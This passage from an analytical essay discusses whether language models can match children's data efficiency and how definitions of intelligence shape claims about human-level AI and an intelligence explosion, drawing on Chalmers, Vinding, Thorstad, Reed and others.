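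The challenge also gives models some advantages over children. Most of the models in Bazin and colleagues' review went through their data between three and ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words can process a billion words in training. The organisers argued that people can also go back over language they remember, but since the third challenge they have capped the number of passes at ten. On the other hand, the models in these tracks never see the objects that people are talking about.

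Making the training text more like what children hear has not reliably helped. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn in different ways. That seems likely, but another possible explanation is that the words matter less than the gestures and shared attention that come with them.

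### How far better training methods can go

Other researchers have tried to get more out of a small amount of text without imitating childhood. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited models to 200 million tokens of web text, the number Patel gives for a human childhood, but didn't limit computing power. With the usual methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large gave worse results, because the model began to memorise its training text.

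They corrected this by increasing weight decay to up to 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay continually shrinks the parameters, which discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

| Training method | Estimated best possible loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
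| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows extrapolate to infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. With stronger weight decay, the exponent for parameters was 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34, so models approached their limit much faster as they grew. But the exponent for data hardly differed between methods, ranging from 0.23 to 0.24. If that holds at larger scales, these methods reduce the data needed by a constant factor, regardless of how much data is available.

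Kim and colleagues also gave an existing model extra training in maths. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens and averaged them. Together the copies scored 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from better settings, since processing less text between updates raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 34.5% when it was trained on the 4 billion tokens.

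Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token, while Chinchilla's rule would give one parameter for every 20 tokens.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) explains why some earlier methods for small datasets get worse with more computing. These methods don't use ensembles, and they keep settings such as weight decay fixed, although larger models and repeated passes over the data need more weight decay. On 100 million tokens, the earlier method reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. With adjusted settings and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 with the same computing and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

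These results support both sides. Developers had neglected data efficiency, as Patel's opponents say, and a few teams improved it substantially within a year or so. But savings by a factor of four to ten, or even 17.5, are far smaller than a factor of 50,000. The teams also used small models, and nobody knows how many such improvements remain.

### One training run, billions of uses

Patel himself doubts that the gap prevents AI from being profitable. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one would not be worth hiring, because they could work on only one project at a time. A model can be trained on those programs once and then used in billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each, which is the most that even a perfectly data-efficient learner could save.

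Collecting data to train a machine for a rare task can cost more than employing a person. Suppose it costs $1 million to collect examples of a procedure that one factory will carry out 100 times. The data then costs $10,000 per use, which is more than it would cost to employ someone who can learn the procedure in an afternoon. The same applies to tasks that change before developers can gather enough data. Patel thinks software engineering involves many unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

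Serving many users from one training run makes a model more useful, but not a better learner. Someone who defines intelligence as data efficiency would rate the model the same after one session as after a billion. If intelligence is instead defined as benefit per unit of data, counting every user's benefit, a very inefficient learner could rate as highly intelligent after a billion sessions.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how AI can learn from less data. One reader called the plan circular because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. It isn't strictly circular, since evolution learned far more slowly than people do and still produced them. But that precedent doesn't show the plan will work or how long it would take.

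### An experiment that could separate the two sides

The most direct test of the argument from size would be to train a brain-sized model on a childhood's worth of words. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes something similar. He suggests that brains learn efficiently because they are enormous relative to their data and learn in large, noisy steps. A network trained this way should memorise little and perform poorly until late in training, but eventually generalise well.

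The computation seems manageable. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 200 million tokens, repeated ten times, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice the training compute of Gopher, a 2021 language model from Google DeepMind. Memory would be a bigger problem, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

If Patel is right, this model should do about as well as an ordinary one trained on roughly ten times as much text. If it did as well as models trained on trillions of tokens, size would explain most of the gap. If it fell short of them, the result would be less decisive, because the opponents could blame the lack of sensory experience. To test that explanation, researchers would have to add years of video and the chance to act in a simulated world, then see whether the model could learn to drive in about 20 hours.

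If it still couldn't, people must have either better priors from evolution or a better way of learning. A version of Dubey's disguised game could help distinguish these explanations if its objects and movement followed new rules that neither people nor the model had reason to expect. If people still learned much faster, it would be harder to attribute their advantage to priors.

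## Which claims about AI change with the definition

Even if machines learned from as little data as people, that would not settle whether they are as intelligent, because only some definitions make data efficiency part of intelligence. Four cases show how much depends on the choice:

- a champion Go program that its developers have finished training, which beats every human player but can do nothing else
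- a lookup table with a good stored response to every situation it will ever meet, which nobody could actually build
- a current language-model agent such as GPT-6 Astra
- a two-year-old child

The entries below are rough judgements, since nobody has given all four the same tests.

| Definition of intelligence | Go program | Lookup table | Language-model agent | Two-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
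| Solving hard problems | High, but only in Go | Highest | High | Very low |
| Having many abilities that go together | Very low | Highest | High | Low |
| Achieving goals in many environments | Very low | Highest | Fairly high | Uncertain |
| Achieving goals with few resources | Very low | Almost zero | Depends on the resource | Depends on the resource |
| Predicting data | Very low | Highest, or lowest if its size counts | High | Low for text, better for everyday events |
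| Learning new skills efficiently | Zero | Zero | Uncertain | High |
| Turning data into benefit | Low | Zero | High if every user's benefit counts | High for the child |
| Matching adults across many tasks | Fails | Passes | Depends on the list of tasks | Fails |

The Go program ranks above the child only if solving one kind of hard problem is enough for intelligence. AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* explains that people can be tempted by both rankings because they call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do.

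The lookup table ranks first under any definition that counts only success. It ranks last if the definition also considers learning, resources or, as the Hutter Prize does, the size of the table itself.

Two people who both define intelligence as efficient learning could still disagree about whether Astra or the child is more intelligent. The child learns everyday language more efficiently, while Astra does far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games, though nobody knows how much its earlier training helped.

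### Setting the word aside

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Luke Muehlhauser shows how to find out whether a disagreement is only about a word by no longer using that word. He starts with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says yes because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air, while Barry says no because he means an experience in somebody's brain. Both accept that the tree causes vibrations and that nobody hears them, so without the word "sound" they have nothing left to argue about.

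Muehlhauser recommends treating "intelligence" like a forbidden word in the party game Taboo, where a player has to get a partner to say "baseball", for example, without using words such as "sport" or "bat". People arguing about intelligence would have to say "problem-solving ability", or whatever else they meant.

The first definition substituted for "intelligence" may not be the right one. Muehlhauser tries "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. With the money, Muehlhauser could achieve many more goals but would be no more intelligent. He therefore divides the ability by the resources used, which leads him to Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization.

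In the online discussion *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a participant answers a similar objection without dividing by anything. The participant argues that Legg and Hutter's measure already ignores wealth, because money belongs to one state of the world, whereas an agent takes its reasoning into every environment. This seems right, and it shows that "ability to achieve goals" can mean either power in the actual world or success across many possible worlds.

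Muehlhauser then goes back to saying "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asks readers to translate it each time. They may forget, so it is safer to leave the word out of any step an argument depends on.

### Machines now match people

The claim that an AI system is as intelligent as a human could mean that it does certain tasks as well as a certain group of people, that it learns new tasks from as little data as people do, or that an employer could use it in place of a person. Some of these can be true while others are false.

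For example, Tom Reed observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI could outscore Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam while remaining nowhere near able to practise law. The exam result is good evidence of how well AI answers exam questions. To find out whether a current agent can do a junior lawyer's job, a firm could give the agent and some junior lawyers the same randomly chosen several weeks of work, and have partners grade the results without knowing who produced them.

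Two people might accept the results of such a trial and still disagree about whether the agent was intelligent. If one of them expected the agent to fail in unfamiliar cases because of how it produces its answers, the disagreement would be about facts, and testing the agent on more of those cases would help settle it. If they expected the same behaviour in every case, they would be disagreeing about what "intelligent" means, or perhaps about something else, such as whether the agent was conscious.

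### Machines could far exceed people

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests in *The Singularity* that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. No accepted scale measures either distance, so "far" needs a clearer definition.

Numbers can make such claims look more exact than they are. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) discusses a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" could mean for this to be true and still support the conclusions people draw from it. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives about that factor, and computer hardware has grown at roughly that rate, but it doesn't follow that machines have become 33 million times better at any task people care about.

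The remaining question is how far AI could surpass people at particular tasks. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person. Nobody will ever be far better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. It is less clear how much room there is for improvement in designing drugs or persuading voters. One piece of evidence would come from comparing a large team given a year with one expert given a week. If the team does much better, the expert must be well below the limit.

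Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently produced a species near the upper limit of cognition. That is a good reason to expect that some tasks could be done far better than humans do them, but it doesn't identify which ones. Being far better at one task also may not help much with another. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, accepts that John von Neumann was a mathematical genius of the highest rank, but doubts that this would have made him good at taking over the world.

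Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Chalmers thinks that machines with apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

### An intelligence explosion could occur

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that people would be left far behind.

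Alexander's example in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* shows that the idea needs no mystical essence of intelligence. If a box with a very tight lid contains steroids, only a strong person can open it, and that person can then take the steroids and become stronger still. Alexander thinks something similar has already happened with intelligence. People became clever enough to invent writing, which helped them learn from each other, and later to add iodine to their diets, which raised IQ scores by a few points.

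A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Alexander published the essay, objected that this shows only that intelligence can increase over time, which isn't an explosion in the frightening sense. Alexander claims only that the idea of an explosion is coherent, not that one will happen.

An intelligence explosion would need a long series of gains, each large enough to make the next one possible. Suppose each box in a long row holds a dose that makes a person stronger. Opening the first box takes a strength of 100, and each lid after it takes 10% more strength than the last. Someone who starts at 100 can open them all if every dose adds 12%. If every dose adds 8%, that person reaches 108 after the first box and can't open the second, which takes 110.

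#### The argument without intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on a single scale. Chalmers shows that the argument can do without one. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, which he calls *G* and *H*, and makes three assumptions:

- People can create systems with more of *G* than people have.
- If one system has more of *G* than another, the best system it could create has more of *G* by at least the same ratio.
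- A large enough increase in *G* always increases *H*, which is something people care about.

For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can create a system with 110. That system can then create one with at least 121, which can create one with at least 133. After 49 generations, *G* is more than 100 times its starting value. If *H* rises a hundredfold only when *G* rises a thousandfold, *H* takes 73 generations to rise that much.

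Chalmers adds that this will happen only if nothing prevents systems from using their capacities. A war might stop the work, resources might run out, or people or machines might decide not to build successors. He thinks a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is the most likely obstacle.

The second assumption is the crucial one. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed. He finds proportionate gains plausible because small differences in ability between people can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person invents nothing important. But Turing is an exceptional case chosen with hindsight, and his success presumably depended on opportunity as well as ability.

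The third assumption could also fail. Programming ability might grow enormously without making machines any better at ending wars. Chalmers replies that *H* doesn't have to rise in the programmers. A brilliant designer who isn't happy might still be able to create happy systems.

#### How the definition changes the answer

Some measures of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion whatever machines did. Universal intelligence has a maximum, which is AIXI's score, so a system at half the maximum could at most double its score. A predictor's average surprisal can't fall below the level set by the part of the data that nobody can predict. If intelligence means matching people at every task on a list, a machine that already does so can't score any higher. If intelligence means efficiency, a machine that gained power only by adding chips would not become more intelligent.

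Chalmers also notes that if the argument succeeds for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or explosive. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitions reasonably well. It would be clearer still to predict something that doesn't depend on the scale, such as how many years machines will take to design a chip that uses a tenth of the energy.

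### Is it intelligence or equipment?

Vinding doubts that a big brain is the main reason humans rule the earth. He says that a clever person without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. He describes human abilities as "tools all the way down", counting the brain as one tool alongside hands, vocal cords and everything that culture has produced.

Vinding (2022) notes in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that brains don't seem to have become larger or more advanced in the last 20,000 years, but technology has changed beyond recognition. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology, in *The intelligence explosion revisited*.

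Machines already help to improve machines. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to run the software that designs the next ones. Better chips allow better designs, yet by 2010 Intel's growth was slowing. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy.

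Suppose a new chip takes 60 days to design and 40 days to manufacture and test. If machines do the design work a thousand times faster, the whole project is only about 2.5 times as fast, because manufacturing and testing still take 40 days.

The Intel example is weaker than it looks, though. Intel's computers improved but its engineers' thinking didn't, so the slowest part of the process may have stayed the same. In Good's scenario, the designers improve too. Rejecting the idea of a single self-improving machine also doesn't rule out explosive growth. Vinding mentions that Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler expect progress to be spread across many AI systems but still think very fast growth is quite likely.

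Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept, but disputes the assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. By 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more on labour and equipment. This example is only partial evidence against an intelligence explosion, because machines that could do research might make the extra labour cheap, though extra factories and experiments would still cost money.

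Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion. Evidence from AI itself would be more direct. It would favor the prediction of an explosion if each generation of models produced a larger improvement in the next one for the same amount of computing and experimentation, and count against it if the improvements shrank.

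### Is it intelligence or practice?

Reed accepts that AI systems are beginning to build their successors, but doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce machines that are superhuman at everything. He thinks models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, AI developers have text about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. He writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive shows how founders raised money step by step.

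He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model might learn to write convincing advice about a board game without learning to play it well. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist.

Reed also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, since researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaved like a real one. Even in programming, he says, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. He calls the likely result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Test scores would soar, but abilities outside the laboratory would improve much more slowly. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to require years of using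 AI throughout the economy.

In Chalmers's terms, Reed predicts that *G* will grow without increasing *H* enough. The strong correlations between models' benchmark scores and Astra's results on unfamiliar games count somewhat against him, but training may have prepared the models for both. A better test would be to choose kinds of work that developers have no data about, keep them out of training, and see whether models improve at them as they improve at AI research.

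### Does the argument slide between two senses?

In his 2022 essay, Vinding distinguishes individual cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spaceship to the moon takes cognitive abilities, but it also takes factories, fuel and thousands of people. Someone would confuse the two senses by arguing that machines will become more intelligent than people, that more intelligent beings can achieve more, and that machines will therefore be able to achieve almost anything. "Intelligent" refers to cognitive abilities in the first claim, but the conclusion is about the ability to achieve goals.

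Vinding makes the charge mildly. He says that people who expect an intelligence explosion see little difference between the two senses, while he thinks cognitive abilities are only a modest part of what it takes to achieve goals. A reader of the essay went further and criticised Yudkowsky's warning about a superintelligent algorithm with at least a little influence on the world. The reader argued that an algorithm with little influence can't be superintelligent if "superintelligent" means very able to achieve goals. But someone can be very good at achieving goals in most situations and have little power in the present one, like a brilliant general in a prison cell. The reader also suggested that Yudkowsky may simply be confident that great cognitive ability leads to great success.

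The charge partly applies to Alexander's examples. Iodine improved people's brains, whereas writing let people with the same brains do more. He acknowledges this, saying that writing made people smarter "in a practical sense" and may not have raised their IQs. Good's argument starts from intellectual activities and ends with machines that exist, so he must also assume something about how easily somebody can build what the ultraintelligent machine designs.

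Chalmers's version doesn't switch between meanings of "intelligence", because it includes that assumption. His *G* has to increase the capacity to create systems, not just to design them, and he treats the connection with *H* as a separate claim that could be false. Vinding's point about factories and energy then becomes a reason to doubt Chalmers's assumptions. The point seems more useful this way, because evidence can't resolve an ambiguity in a word, but those assumptions can be checked against evidence about chip production or the results of automated research.

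### Which claims survive

A claim that names the system, the task and the people the system is compared with does not depend on how intelligence is defined. The same is true of the claim that machines can greatly outperform people at some valuable tasks, and of Chalmers's conditional claim that a capacity will explode if it amplifies itself enough and nothing intervenes. The objections about bottlenecks and missing data do not depend on the definition either, since they can all be stated without the word "intelligence".

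Whether machines now match people in intelligence depends on the definition, and so does whether an increase in power from more chips would count as an intelligence explosion. People can still argue about which definition suits a particular purpose. If both sides agree on everything the lookup table would do and how it would do it, their dispute over whether it is "really" intelligent is only about the word. Such disputes can still have practical consequences, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft showed.

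Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that debates over whether AGI will transform society are mostly subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than objective disagreements about the technologies themselves. Their description fits Vinding's dispute with those who expect an explosion quite well, since the two sides draw different lessons from the same history. It fits Reed's prediction less well, because that prediction will look wrong if models that get better at AI research also get much better at work that nobody trained them to do.
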